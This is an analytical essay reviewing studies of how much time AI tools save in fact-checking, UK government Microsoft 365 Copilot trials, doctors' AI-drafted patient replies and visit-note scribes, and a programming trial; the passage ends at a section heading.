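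Several features of this study probably made the slowdown larger than it would be in everyday use. The researchers paid people by the hour and told them to put quality before quantity, whereas Spatharioti and colleagues paid a fixed $4, which rewards speed. People with AI help also spent a little time on every sentence rating how useful the help was. The time comparison covers only sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts were right for 60.5% of these, compared with 87.7% of the full set, so people had good reason to be careful. A more reliable fact-checker might save time for someone in a hurry.

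AI can also speed up fact-checking. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises a study by Si and colleagues (2024), which found that people verified claims faster with a chatbot's help than by reading Wikipedia passages, with similar accuracy. In that study, people could use the chatbot in place of the passages, whereas in Jain and colleagues' study the AI's output was added to the research people could do themselves. So an AI fact-checker can save time, provided that people read its output instead of the sources.

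### The time saved by not checking

In Spatharioti and colleagues' study, a choice took 1.6 minutes with the AI tool and 3.4 with the search engine, which gives a rough idea of how much checking someone can do before the saving disappears. If every check meant repeating the whole search, a person who checked more than about half of the answers would lose time overall, and checking all of them would take the total to five minutes per choice. But confirming a known figure is usually quicker than finding it. If a check took half as long as a search, checking every answer would bring the total to 3.3 minutes, about the same as not using AI.

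How much people check a chatbot's answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, along with a chatbot's answers, which were wrong half the time. People could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others none, depending largely on how much they already trusted chatbots. The same assistant could therefore speed up one person and slow down another on the same question.

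People who checked answers with another AI source were more accurate, but those who checked with ordinary web search were not. In *Search in Transition* (2026), by contrast, students working on English test problems were most accurate when they combined a chatbot with a search engine. They also took the longest, about 35 minutes compared with 31 for those who used only a search engine, while students who used only a chatbot were faster. The students chose which tools to use, so differences in ability or care may explain part of the result.

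When AI helps people find facts faster, they may sometimes spend the time saved on checking them. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested AI-generated links that help readers find related details in a document's text and figures. Readers with the links gave better answers than those without them but took about as long. The researchers think readers may have found the details sooner and then used the extra time to double-check.

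People would save more time if they checked only the answers likely to be wrong. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues marked figures in red when the model, this time the older GPT-3, had low confidence in them. On a comparison that the model tended to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without any marks, 53% with the red marks, and 58% when the tool also marked high-confidence figures in green. Most people who saw the marks sent at least one more query, which took some extra time.

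They spent that time mostly where it was useful. Among people who began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 followed up on the question the model usually got right, compared with 15 of 31 on the one it usually got wrong. But the researchers had made the warnings unusually dependable. They gave the model the correct measurements for nearly every query except the first one on the difficult comparison, so its low-confidence figures and its mistakes mostly appeared together. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong figure with high confidence, and people who check only the marked figures would miss the error.

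## Emails, reports, spreadsheets and slides in a UK government trial

Office documents usually take longer to produce than a thank-you message or a quick look-up, so AI can save more time on them. Other people also have to use them, so a mistake can take up a colleague's time too. The UK's Department for Business and Trade trialled Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, from October to December 2024. About 70% of the 1,000 licences went to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff.

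The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) gives task times from two sources. Licence holders returned 300 usable diaries of what they had done with Copilot in a week. Researchers also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. The results conflict on some tasks, most clearly on spreadsheets.

### Four tasks against the clock

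Each of the 11 people attended one of two sessions. In the first, three people with Copilot and three without it analysed an invented dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide for senior staff. In the second, three people with Copilot and two without it summarised the similarities and differences between two reports, then wrote a short email to senior staff about them.

People shared their screens and thought aloud, and the researchers timed the tasks from the recordings. A researcher who did not know which participants had used Copilot then scored the work from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether it answered the questions correctly) and quality (such as tone and layout). The table gives average times in minutes and seconds.

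| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Change | Accuracy, with and without | Quality, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | +22% | 1.5 and 2.7 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | −42% | 1.5 and 5 | 1 and 2 |
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | −70% | 4 and 2.5 | 4 and 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | −3% | 4.3 and 4 | 4.7 and 3.5 |

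Copilot sped up the summary most, probably because it could go through two reports that people without it had to read. Copilot users also scored higher on the summary, so they don't seem to have saved time by handing in worse work. The email needed no such reading, since people had just written the summary it was based on. Copilot users finished the email only 13 seconds sooner, though they scored somewhat better on it. Yu and colleagues likewise found no reliable time saving on thank-you messages.

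Copilot may not have saved any time on slides once corrections are counted. Copilot users finished 7 minutes 43 seconds sooner, but their slides scored 1.5 for accuracy, while everyone without Copilot got full marks. If correcting such a slide takes longer than the time saved, the task takes longer overall with Copilot. Someone who discarded the slide and started again by hand would need about 29 minutes in total, 58% longer than without Copilot.

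Copilot users lost time on the spreadsheet even before correcting any mistakes. Those mistakes could have carried over to the slide, which presented the same results. But they can't fully explain the bad slides, because people without Copilot made perfectly accurate slides after analyses that scored only 2.7 on average.

Users interviewed for the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) described similar trouble with Excel. They said Copilot struggled to interpret complex datasets, make charts and handle intricate formatting.

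The software in these trials is about two years old, and AI models have improved a great deal since. The spreadsheet and slide results are the most likely to be out of date, because the main problem in those tasks was poor output. A better model would help less with the email task, where Copilot's output was already good and people still took seven and a half minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade has since changed its own AI tool. According to its *From Redbox to Assist* (2026), staff now choose from tools for particular jobs, including one that checks the quality of submissions, instead of starting with a blank chat. The department made the change partly because of feedback that AI could stop documents coming back for corrections, which would reduce the time spent fixing them.

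### How little eleven people can show

If Copilot made no difference to the summary, the three fastest of the five people would still all be in the Copilot group one time in ten. In the other session, with three people in each group, the chance would be one in twenty. Researchers usually count equally extreme results in either direction, which doubles these chances to 20% and 10%. None of the four tasks could therefore have given a result significant at the usual 5% level based on the order of the times alone, however consistent the times were.

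The size of the gap makes the summary result more believable than the others. The two people without Copilot spent a combined 83 minutes on the summary. The researchers designed each session to fit into an hour, and the email took about eight minutes. If the sessions kept to the hour, each person spent at most about 52 minutes on the summary, so each must have spent at least about 31, which is still about two and a half times the Copilot users' average. One unusually slow person therefore can't explain the gap, though two fairly slow people could.

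The scores also have problems. Three whole-number scores can't average 1.5, so either the researcher gave half marks or one Copilot user's work is missing from the Excel and slide scores. Some Copilot users also added the department's standard AI disclaimer to their work. Unless someone removed it before scoring, the scorer could tell that those people had used Copilot.

The Department for Business and Trade warns that differences in skill may have affected the results and treats the timed tasks only as a supplement to the diaries.

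### From a diary entry to hours saved

The diaries cover far more work than the timed sessions, 1,424 uses of Copilot in all. For each use, people entered how many hours the task had taken and how many they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department then worked out the saving in three steps:

1. It subtracted the time with Copilot from the estimated time without it, which gives t_H − t_A.
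2. If the person had not used Copilot's output, it replaced the result with −t_A, so that all the time spent counted as a loss.
3. It did the same if the person had done the task only because they had Copilot.

Suppose someone spends half an hour making a picture with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand. The first step gives a saving of 1.5 hours. If the picture goes unused, the entry becomes a loss of half an hour, a drop of two hours, which is the full estimated unaided time (t_H). Every entry that changes from a saving to a loss lowers the total by its t_H, so an average falls most where people threw away a lot of output or did a lot of extra tasks.

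The table shows average hours saved per use after each step, starting with the tasks whose figures changed least.

| Task | Step 1: estimated saving | Step 2: unused output as a loss | Step 3: extra tasks as a loss too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Meeting notes and summaries | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
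| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Slides | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Reviewing code | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The time saved on drafting hardly changes, because people mostly used the drafts and would have had to write the documents anyway. Making images goes from one of the larger savings to a loss, because unused images reduce the average saving by 1.2 hours and images that people would not otherwise have made reduce it by another 0.8.

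Scheduling saved no time on average before accounting for unused output, and lost half an hour per entry after. But there were only 14 scheduling entries, so the total loss was seven hours, and one or two long entries could account for all of it. There were also only 22 image entries.

Multiplying each average by its number of entries, then dividing by 300 diaries and five working days, gives a rough saving per person per day. It is about 56 minutes after the first step, 47 after the second and 25 after the third. More than half of the reported saving therefore disappears, mostly in the last step.

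Even 25 minutes may be too high for the average licence holder. Only 32% of those asked returned a usable diary, and volunteers wrote 82% of those diaries. By a rough count, 35% of volunteers took part, compared with 18% of people who got a licence at random. The two groups were about equally satisfied with Copilot, but people who had found little use for it may have been less willing to fill in a diary. The diary form may also have caused errors. It asked for hours, and the department removed some entries because people had evidently entered minutes.

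### Whether extra work is lost time

The third step is correct because nobody saves two hours on a picture they would not otherwise have made. An office that added up the unadjusted savings would count hours that no one would have worked. But people still spent half an hour on the picture, which they could have used for something else.

Still, counting the whole half-hour as a loss assumes that the picture was worth nothing. People who choose sensibly do an extra task because they expect it to be worth at least the time it takes. Its net value would then be zero or more, but less than the full estimated saving, since the task wasn't worth doing by hand. METR's example of the engineer who makes more code changes once they become quicker raises the same problem. The argument is weaker in a trial, where people may make pictures mainly to see what a new tool can do.

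The diary asked whether people would have done the task that week without a licence, so answering no didn't always mean the task was extra work. Someone who would have done it the following week or asked a colleague also had to answer no. In both cases Copilot may have saved time on work that had to be done anyway. One user told the Department for Work and Pensions that Copilot had saved colleagues time because the user no longer had to ask them for help. Another was getting through important but not urgent projects that they would otherwise have had no time for. Under the third step, tasks like these could count as pure losses.

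The second step can also overstate losses. Suppose someone spends 20 minutes on a draft with Copilot, gives up on it and writes the document by hand in an hour. Using Copilot added 20 minutes. But the diary question was how long the task took to complete, so they might well enter 80 minutes, and the calculation would then count all 80 as a loss. Even an unused answer can be useful, such as when it helps someone see which argument to leave out.

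A test of whether Copilot speeds up existing work would be better without the extra tasks, which people would not have done without Copilot, because there is no real unaided time to compare them with. The published averages don't allow those tasks to be removed. The figures after the second step come closest in one way, since they don't count extra work as a loss, but they include guesses about how long the extra tasks would have taken without Copilot. For images, the result could be anything from a saving of 0.3 hours to a loss of 0.5 hours, depending on how much the extra pictures were worth.

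### Where the diaries and the stopwatch disagree

Data analysis had one of the largest savings in the diaries, at two hours per use before adjustment and 36 minutes after. In the timed session, it took four and a half minutes longer with Copilot. Copilot saved almost eight minutes on slides in the timed session, but no time in the diaries after adjustment. The department's blog summary, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025), lists slides among the tasks on which Copilot saved no time, which is true only of the diaries.

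The average saving reported in the diaries was 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, per email across 165 emails, but people without Copilot needed less than eight minutes for the whole email in the test. The Department for Business and Trade nevertheless describes the savings from both sources as similarly small. Some of the emails in the diaries were probably longer or more delicate than the one in the test, but an average saving of 12 minutes still seems high. People may have rounded small savings up to a convenient fraction of an hour.

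The diaries and the timed test agree reasonably well only on summaries, with 48 minutes saved per use in the diaries and 29 in the test. Two of the four tasks conflict, so the department is too generous in concluding that the timed tasks show similar trends to the diaries and that bias had little effect on the diaries. The sessions also included so few people that even four matching results would have been weak support for this conclusion.

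The results on data analysis may conflict for several reasons. One is that people chose which tasks to record by choosing when to use Copilot, while in the test the researchers chose the task. Someone who knows that Copilot is bad at charts will make a chart by hand and not record it in the diary. Nobody can save two hours on a job that takes 20 minutes, so the diary entries must also include much larger pieces of work. Some may not have involved a spreadsheet, since data analysts told the Department for Work and Pensions that using Copilot to write code saved them time.

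The researchers wanted people with enough Excel experience for the Excel session, so they chose participants who worked in analysis, finance or project delivery. People who already know the right formula have little to gain from asking Copilot for it, but those who would have had to look it up might have been faster with Copilot. The diaries may include more entries from people like that.

Diary writers may also have overlooked errors. In at least 74% of the data-analysis entries, they said they were satisfied with Copilot, yet the Copilot users' analyses in the test scored 1.5 out of 5. In 15% of the entries, they said they hadn't checked the output or that checking wasn't comparable with and without AI. If nobody notices a wrong total, the task looks like a quick success in the diary, and if a colleague finds the error a week later, the time spent fixing it isn't recorded there.

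When people did compare checking times, they reported spending less time on checking than they would have without Copilot in 51% of the email entries and 48% of the meeting entries. They reported more checking in 30% of the slide entries, which fits the poor slides in the test. The answers don't show whether people spent less time checking emails because Copilot's emails needed fewer corrections or because they looked at them less carefully.

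The timed results leave out the most common use, transcribing or summarising a meeting, which made up 16% of diary entries. The researchers could not fit it into an hour-long session. Copilot should speed this task up, since it can write the notes during the meeting, but the saving of 0.7 hours per meeting is based entirely on people's own estimates.

### Minutes a day in other departments

The best-known British figure is 26 minutes saved a day, from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The trial involved 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies over the same three months. The Department for Business and Trade was one of the 12, so the two results are not fully independent. At the end, 7,115 people estimated their average daily saving by choosing a time band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". To calculate the average, the researchers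 used the middle of each band and counted the highest as 60 minutes.

That is almost the same as the 25 minutes a day from the adjusted diaries, but probably by coincidence. The survey made no deduction for unused output or extra tasks, and without those deductions the diaries give 56 minutes. People seem to report a much larger total saving when they estimate it task by task than when they estimate a whole day at once.

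Respondents also used Copilot more than the average licence holder. Only 2% of them had never used it, while about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The average for all licence holders is therefore probably below 26 minutes. However, counting the highest band as exactly 60 minutes lowers the figure.

#### A comparison with people who had no licence

The Department for Work and Pensions asked 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without about the time they spent on eight routine tasks, rather than relying only on users' estimates of the time they had saved. It used a statistical model to adjust for differences in grade, age, job and interest in AI, and reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day.

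The 19 minutes is the average of the eight task figures, which range from 9 to 26 minutes a day. The eight figures add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe as a total saving because only 30% of the same users said they saved more than an hour. The 19 minutes therefore can't be compared directly with the Government Digital Service's 26, which is for the whole day.

The result also depends heavily on whether the model adjusts for interest in AI. The model gives 11 minutes (statistical margin 9 to 14) when it accounts for grade, age, job and similar factors, and 19 minutes (17 to 22) when it also accounts for that interest. The margins don't overlap, so the choice of adjustments matters more here than chance does. The department attributes the increase to keen users, who it says would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot, for example because they like to refine their emails.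 But people rated their original interest after months of using Copilot, so a good experience may have affected how they remembered it.

#### Savings by task

Multiplying the diary savings per use by how often people used Copilot for each task gives minutes saved per person per day. The table compares these with the figures from the two surveys, all in minutes. The Government Digital Service does not make clear whether its task figures are per day.

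| Task | Diaries, per use | Diaries, per person per day | Government Digital Service | Department for Work and Pensions, per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | +78 | +5.9 | +24 | +20 |
| Meeting notes and summaries | +42 | +6.5 | – | +9 |
| Searching for information | +42 | +1.6 | – | +26 |
| Data analysis | +36 | +1.1 | – | +15 |
| Writing emails | +12 | +1.3 | – | +25 |
| Slides | 0 | 0 | +19 | – |
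| Scheduling | −36 | −0.3 | +9 | +19 |

Some of the Department for Work and Pensions' categories are slightly broader because it counts editing as drafting and coding as data analysis. Its staff also used Copilot more. Of those surveyed, 65% said they used it daily, whereas about 30% of licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade used it on a typical working day. These differences could explain a twofold gap or somewhat more, but not the gap between 25 minutes a day on emails and one minute.

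Meeting notes are the one task where the two sources' results are roughly consistent, despite the gap between 42 minutes and 9 minutes. People summarised fewer than one meeting a week with Copilot, so a large saving per meeting averages only a few minutes a day.

The sources disagree on whether Copilot saves time on scheduling. The Government Digital Service asked people how much time they had saved, and the lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so its survey couldn't show whether Copilot had made any task slower.

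#### Licences given out at random

HM Revenue & Customs, the UK's tax authority, randomly allocated 3,000 Copilot licences. According to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, participants saved about 60 minutes a week after adjusting for uneven use and for who answered the survey. That is 12 minutes a day, less than half of the cross-government figure. A lower figure makes sense because random allocation gives many licences to people who never asked for one, not just to keen volunteers. The savings are still the participants' own estimates.

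Other British trials have reported larger time savings. Constantin (2026), in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, describes a trial with 30,000 health service staff that reported savings of 43 minutes a day. Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, reports that government programmers saved 56 minutes a day in a trial of two AI coding assistants.

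Small differences in these averages add up across an employer's whole staff. Horton (2025), in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, reports that the tax authority planned to have 50,000 licences in 2026, and cites a projection from an earlier pilot there of two million hours saved a year. Spread over 50,000 people, that is 40 hours each, or a little under an hour a week. If they each saved 26 minutes a day, the total would be almost five million hours a year.

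## Doctors' notes and replies to patients

Doctors do much of their writing in an electronic health record, the software that holds patients' histories, test results and messages. The software records the time of each click, so researchers can time thousands of real tasks. AI now drafts visit notes and replies to patients' messages in these records. So far, it has saved doctors a modest amount of time on notes and little or none on replies.

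### Timing a reply by its clicks

When a patient's message arrives, the AI drafts a reply, usually within a minute. The doctor later sees the message and the draft together and clicks to start from the draft or a blank page. The doctor doesn't have to write a prompt or wait for an answer, so the only extra work is reading and checking the draft.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, used the log at UC San Diego to split the time doctors spent on a message into read time and reply time. Read time runs from when the doctor last selects the message to the click that starts a reply, and reply time runs from that click until the doctor sends the reply.

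Recorded read times include interruptions, such as phone calls. A similar study at Stanford, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), excluded any time over 3,000 seconds, but a 40-minute interruption would still have counted. That is probably one reason its average read time was 113 seconds, while the median in San Diego was about 25.

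The recorded time can also leave out some of the work. A doctor may read a message, look up a test result elsewhere in the record and then reopen the message, which could restart the timer. If a draft made that search shorter or longer, the recorded time might not change.

### The first drafts, in 2023

In San Diego, 52 primary care doctors volunteered to try AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Twenty-five of them, chosen at random, got the drafts immediately, and the other 27 got them three weeks later. Seventy colleagues did not get them. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and made replies 17.9% longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, though that could be due to chance. A doctor who usually reads for 26 seconds and writes for 70 would spend about six more seconds reading and four fewer writing, so the total time hardly changes.

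Doctors who volunteered for the trial may have done some of the extra reading because they knew they were being studied. Median read time rose from 25 to 29 seconds among those still waiting for drafts, but only from 21 to 22 seconds among colleagues outside the trial.

At Stanford, 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists had GPT-4 drafts of replies to patients for five weeks. On average, they used 20% of the drafts. A reply took 11.8 seconds longer than in the previous five weeks, up from about 260 seconds, though the plausible range is from six seconds faster to 29 seconds slower.

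Clinicians used the drafts so rarely that it is hard to tell how much time a good one saves. The average clinician sent 79 replies and started fewer than nine of them from a draft. Even if each of those drafts had saved half a minute, the average time per reply would have fallen by only about three seconds, far too little for the study to detect.

### Drafts that doctors kept

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied how 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in Groningen used drafts, also from GPT-4, across 919 replies. Clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time, but more than half of those replies shared less than a tenth of their wording with it. Only about one reply in four kept more than a trivial part of the draft. The table gives medians, so the two stages don't add up to the total.

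| Type of reply | Before starting to write | Writing | Total | Words sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s | 34 |
| Draft, mostly discarded | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s | 37 |
| Draft, at least partly kept | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s | 54 |

When clinicians kept an AI draft, they spent 14 fewer seconds writing but took 19 seconds longer to start. Reading a draft of about 50 words takes roughly 13 seconds at an ordinary pace, so reading could account for most of that delay.

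The totals are nearly equal partly because clinicians who kept a draft sent more text. When the draft was short, clinicians who kept it sent 35 words, about as many as when they wrote from scratch, and took 117 seconds instead of 157. So a good draft may save time when it doesn't make the reply longer. But clinicians chose when to use a draft, and the AI probably did best on easy questions that they could have answered quickly anyway.

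NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a larger study of more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts they saw. Replies took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 from scratch, but time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the saving. A saving of 24 seconds on a fifth of messages disappears if staff spend six seconds glancing at each draft they don't use, which is about how much reading time rose in San Diego.

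Results elsewhere are also mixed. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published from 2023 to 2025. In live use, clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and saved time in some studies but not in others.

Newer models may write drafts that need less editing, but the timings above all come from 2023 and 2024. According to Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI*, researchers at Dartmouth have since tested more recent models on 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, comparing the AI's replies with the doctors' own. One of the researchers, Timothy Burdick, warned that a doctor who has to change three-quarters of a draft might do better to start from scratch. The team has left measuring how long the editing actually takes to later work, Patient Care Online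 (2026) reports.

### AI scribes for visit notes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, often through a phone app, and turns it into a draft note for the doctor to edit. Three randomised trials have timed the results:

- Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, assigned 238 doctors at UCLA to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to neither.
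- Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, present a trial at the University of Wisconsin in which 66 clinicians got a scribe called Abridge in three waves, in random order.
- *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) gave DAX to 25 volunteers and compared them with 20 others.

| Trial and product | How often clinicians used it | Change in time on notes |
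|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 29.5% of visits | −9.5% |
| UCLA, DAX | 33.5% of visits | −1.7%, could be chance |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | 71% of notes (median) | −20 minutes per eight-hour day |
| STREAMLINE, DAX | At least 70% of visits, for the seven heaviest users | −1.4 minutes per visit for those seven, could be chance |

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time doctors with Nabla spent on a note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster over the same period, so Nabla probably saved about 23 seconds per note. If all of that saving came from the 29.5% of visits in which doctors used Nabla, it saved about 78 seconds per use.

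Without a comparison group, all 41 seconds would have seemed to be due to the scribe. Ma, Liang and colleagues, who include several researchers from the Stanford study of replies, found that 45 doctors spent 34 seconds less per note than before they had a scribe, though some of that drop may have happened anyway.

#### Differences between products

Doctors at UCLA used DAX slightly more often than Nabla, so low use doesn't explain why DAX saved less time. Going by the published margins of error, the difference between the two products is of borderline statistical significance. The ranking may also change, because vendors can alter a scribe at any time without telling the hospital. Afshar and Baumann point out that the product in week 15 may therefore not work like the one in week 2.

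The 20 minutes a day saved in Wisconsin come to one to two minutes per visit for a clinician who sees ten to twenty patients a day, well above the 23 seconds saved at UCLA. Clinicians in Wisconsin used their scribe more than twice as often, which would explain much of the gap. The notes don't seem to have got worse, since Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports no loss of quality and more accurate billing codes.

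The STREAMLINE result is much weaker evidence. After the trial, the researchers grouped people by how much they had used DAX, so the seven heaviest users may have differed from the others from the start.

The same problem affects a much larger study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026). It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, of whom 1,809 got a scribe, mostly by choice. Those with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on notes per eight hours of scheduled patient time, a fall of 10%. Fewer than a third of them used it in at least half their visits. These heavier users saved 27 minutes and the other scribe users saved 10, but the heavier users may have used it more because it suited their work.

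### Work after hours

Doctors often finish their notes in the evening, but the evidence that scribes let them stop earlier is weaker. Rotenstein and colleagues found that work outside scheduled hours changed by only three minutes, which could be chance. Total time in the record fell by 13 minutes, less than the 16 saved on notes, and they suggest that doctors used some of the saved time for test results, messages and reviewing records.

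In Wisconsin, after-hours work fell by about 11 minutes a day, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme values. Those values came from converting everyone's hours to a standard eight-hour day, which turns half an hour of evening work after one hour of appointments into four hours.

A scribe may also save doctors time on notes without shortening their workday. Doctors who type during visits spend less time on the note with a scribe, but the appointment still lasts as long as the patient needs. They can instead pay more attention to the patient, as clinicians described in interviews after the Wisconsin trial.

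After-hours work can rise at first. I.M. Matters (2025) reports on 66 clinicians who joined a programme combining an AI scribe with human review. Their after-hours work was 32% above its earlier level on day 10 and 42% below it by day 50. AONL's *Study analyzes impact of Providence's ambient AI* reports that after-hours writing also fell only gradually at another US health system. The researchers think clinicians were checking notes in the evening until they got used to the tool. UCLA's trial lasted two months, so its average may include some of this early checking.

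### Why notes gain more than replies

AI can save less time on a reply than on a note, because a reply takes less time to write. Doctors in San Diego spent about 70 seconds writing a reply, while a note at UCLA took four and a half minutes. The San Diego doctors also had to read the AI's draft as well as the patient's message. Office emails in the UK government trial were also short, and Copilot barely sped them up.

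The AI also has less information when it drafts a reply than when it writes a visit note. At Stanford it got the patient's message, the last clinic note and some basic data such as allergies, but not the doctor's decision about what to do. In one example from San Diego, the draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor thought an X-ray would show little and wanted to examine the elbow first, so he or she kept only the draft's opening sentence. By the end of a visit, the doctor has usually made such decisions and said them aloud. A scribe only has to write them down, and the doctor can check the note from memory.

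The average time saved also depends on how hospitals set up the tools. The AI drafts a reply to every eligible message, so doctors spend a few seconds reading even the drafts they don't want, whereas they can leave a scribe off without losing any time. Even if a good reply draft saved as much time as a good draft note, the average saving would be smaller for replies.

But notes also take time that the record system doesn't measure. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a study of 17 family doctors, found that they said some things partly so that the scribe would record them. Describing an examination aloud takes time during the visit that isn't counted as time on the note. The doctors also spent a fair amount of time tidying up the scribe's output before putting it in the record.

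Some results don't fit this explanation. DAX users at UCLA were also writing long notes about things they had just said, but they didn't reliably save time. A scribe's draft can still need a lot of work. One doctor in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, a 2025 study of DAX, complained that DAX couldn't produce a note good enough to close the visit and bill for it. But in Groningen, even short replies were quick when the draft was kept. The time saved therefore depends on both the type of text and how much of the draft the doctor can leave alone.

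A direct test would randomly assign the AI tools for notes and replies among the same group of doctors. The closest evidence comes from two Stanford studies. One found no reliable change in the time spent on replies, and the other found that clinicians saved 34 seconds per note. But the studies covered different groups of clinicians, and neither had a comparison group.

### Lighter work without a faster clock

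Doctors often report less strain even when the log shows no time saved. At UCLA, the DAX group's score for how demanding the work felt fell by 40 points on a 400-point scale compared with doctors without a scribe, though DAX did not reliably save time. Nabla did, and its group's score fell by 32 points. Doctors knew whether they had a scribe, which can affect survey answers more easily than logged times.

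Stanford's survey result on drafted replies is harder to believe. A similar score fell by 14 points out of 100, equivalent to 56 on UCLA's scale and more than with either scribe. Yet the average clinician had started fewer than nine replies from a draft. Fewer than half of the clinicians answered both surveys, and the second was in August, when the work may have felt lighter for other reasons.

The eight primary care pharmacists at Stanford used 44% of their drafts, more than any other group, and those surveyed agreed most strongly that the drafts saved time. According to the log, however, their replies took 54 seconds longer than before. With so few people the slowdown could be chance, but the log shows no sign of the saving they reported.

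Scribe users can also overestimate how much time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users spent 13.6 minutes less per day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most participants said they saved hours each week outside the clinic alone. The survey also included less frequent users, who would normally have saved less time, so their inclusion probably doesn't explain why the reported savings were larger.

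## Software changes in familiar code

In most of the studies so far, AI saved more time on longer jobs, perhaps because the time spent on prompting and reading matters less in them. It reliably sped up five-sentence product reviews but not one-sentence ones, and doctors gained more on visit notes than on replies to patients. But the programming trial by Becker and colleagues is evidence that long tasks can slow down too. Its tasks took two hours on average, and allowing AI made them take 19% longer, which adds about 23 minutes to a two-hour job.

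The trial used tools from February to June 2025, mostly Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Much better models have replaced these, so programmers today can't use the 19% slowdown to predict their own results. The trial still helps explain how AI can slow down a two-hour task.

The slowdown affected longer tasks as well as shorter ones. When the researchers ranked the times in each group from shortest to longest, the times with AI allowed were longer than those without it at nearly every rank. But they had asked the programmers to split jobs of more than two hours where possible, so the trial provides little evidence about work that takes a day or more.

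### How the researchers timed the work

The 16 programmers fixed bugs and added features in software projects they knew well. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code. Another programmer usually reviewed each change before it became part of the project.

Programmers noted how long they actively worked on each task, including any corrections after review. If a reviewer took three days to reply and the corrections took 20 minutes, only the 20 minutes were added to the total. The researchers checked these notes against the screen recordings. For the same set of tasks, the slowdown was 24% based on the notes and 25% based on the recordings.

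The plain averages show a larger slowdown of 34%, partly because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be bigger. Before the coin flip, programmers had estimated how long each task would take without AI. Their estimates averaged 116 minutes for the tasks that later allowed AI and 106 for the others. The researchers adjusted for this difference with a statistical model:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

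Here T is the time the task took, F is the programmer's estimate of how long it would take without AI, and AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not. The model therefore compares tasks that programmers expected to be about equally long. The change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39%.

Corrections after the review took 15 minutes on average with AI and nine without, a difference that could be due to chance. About 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, so the researchers assigned each one the average correction time for its group. When they instead assumed an hour of corrections for the unreviewed tasks in one group and none in the other, the slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which group got the hour.

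### What the screen recordings show

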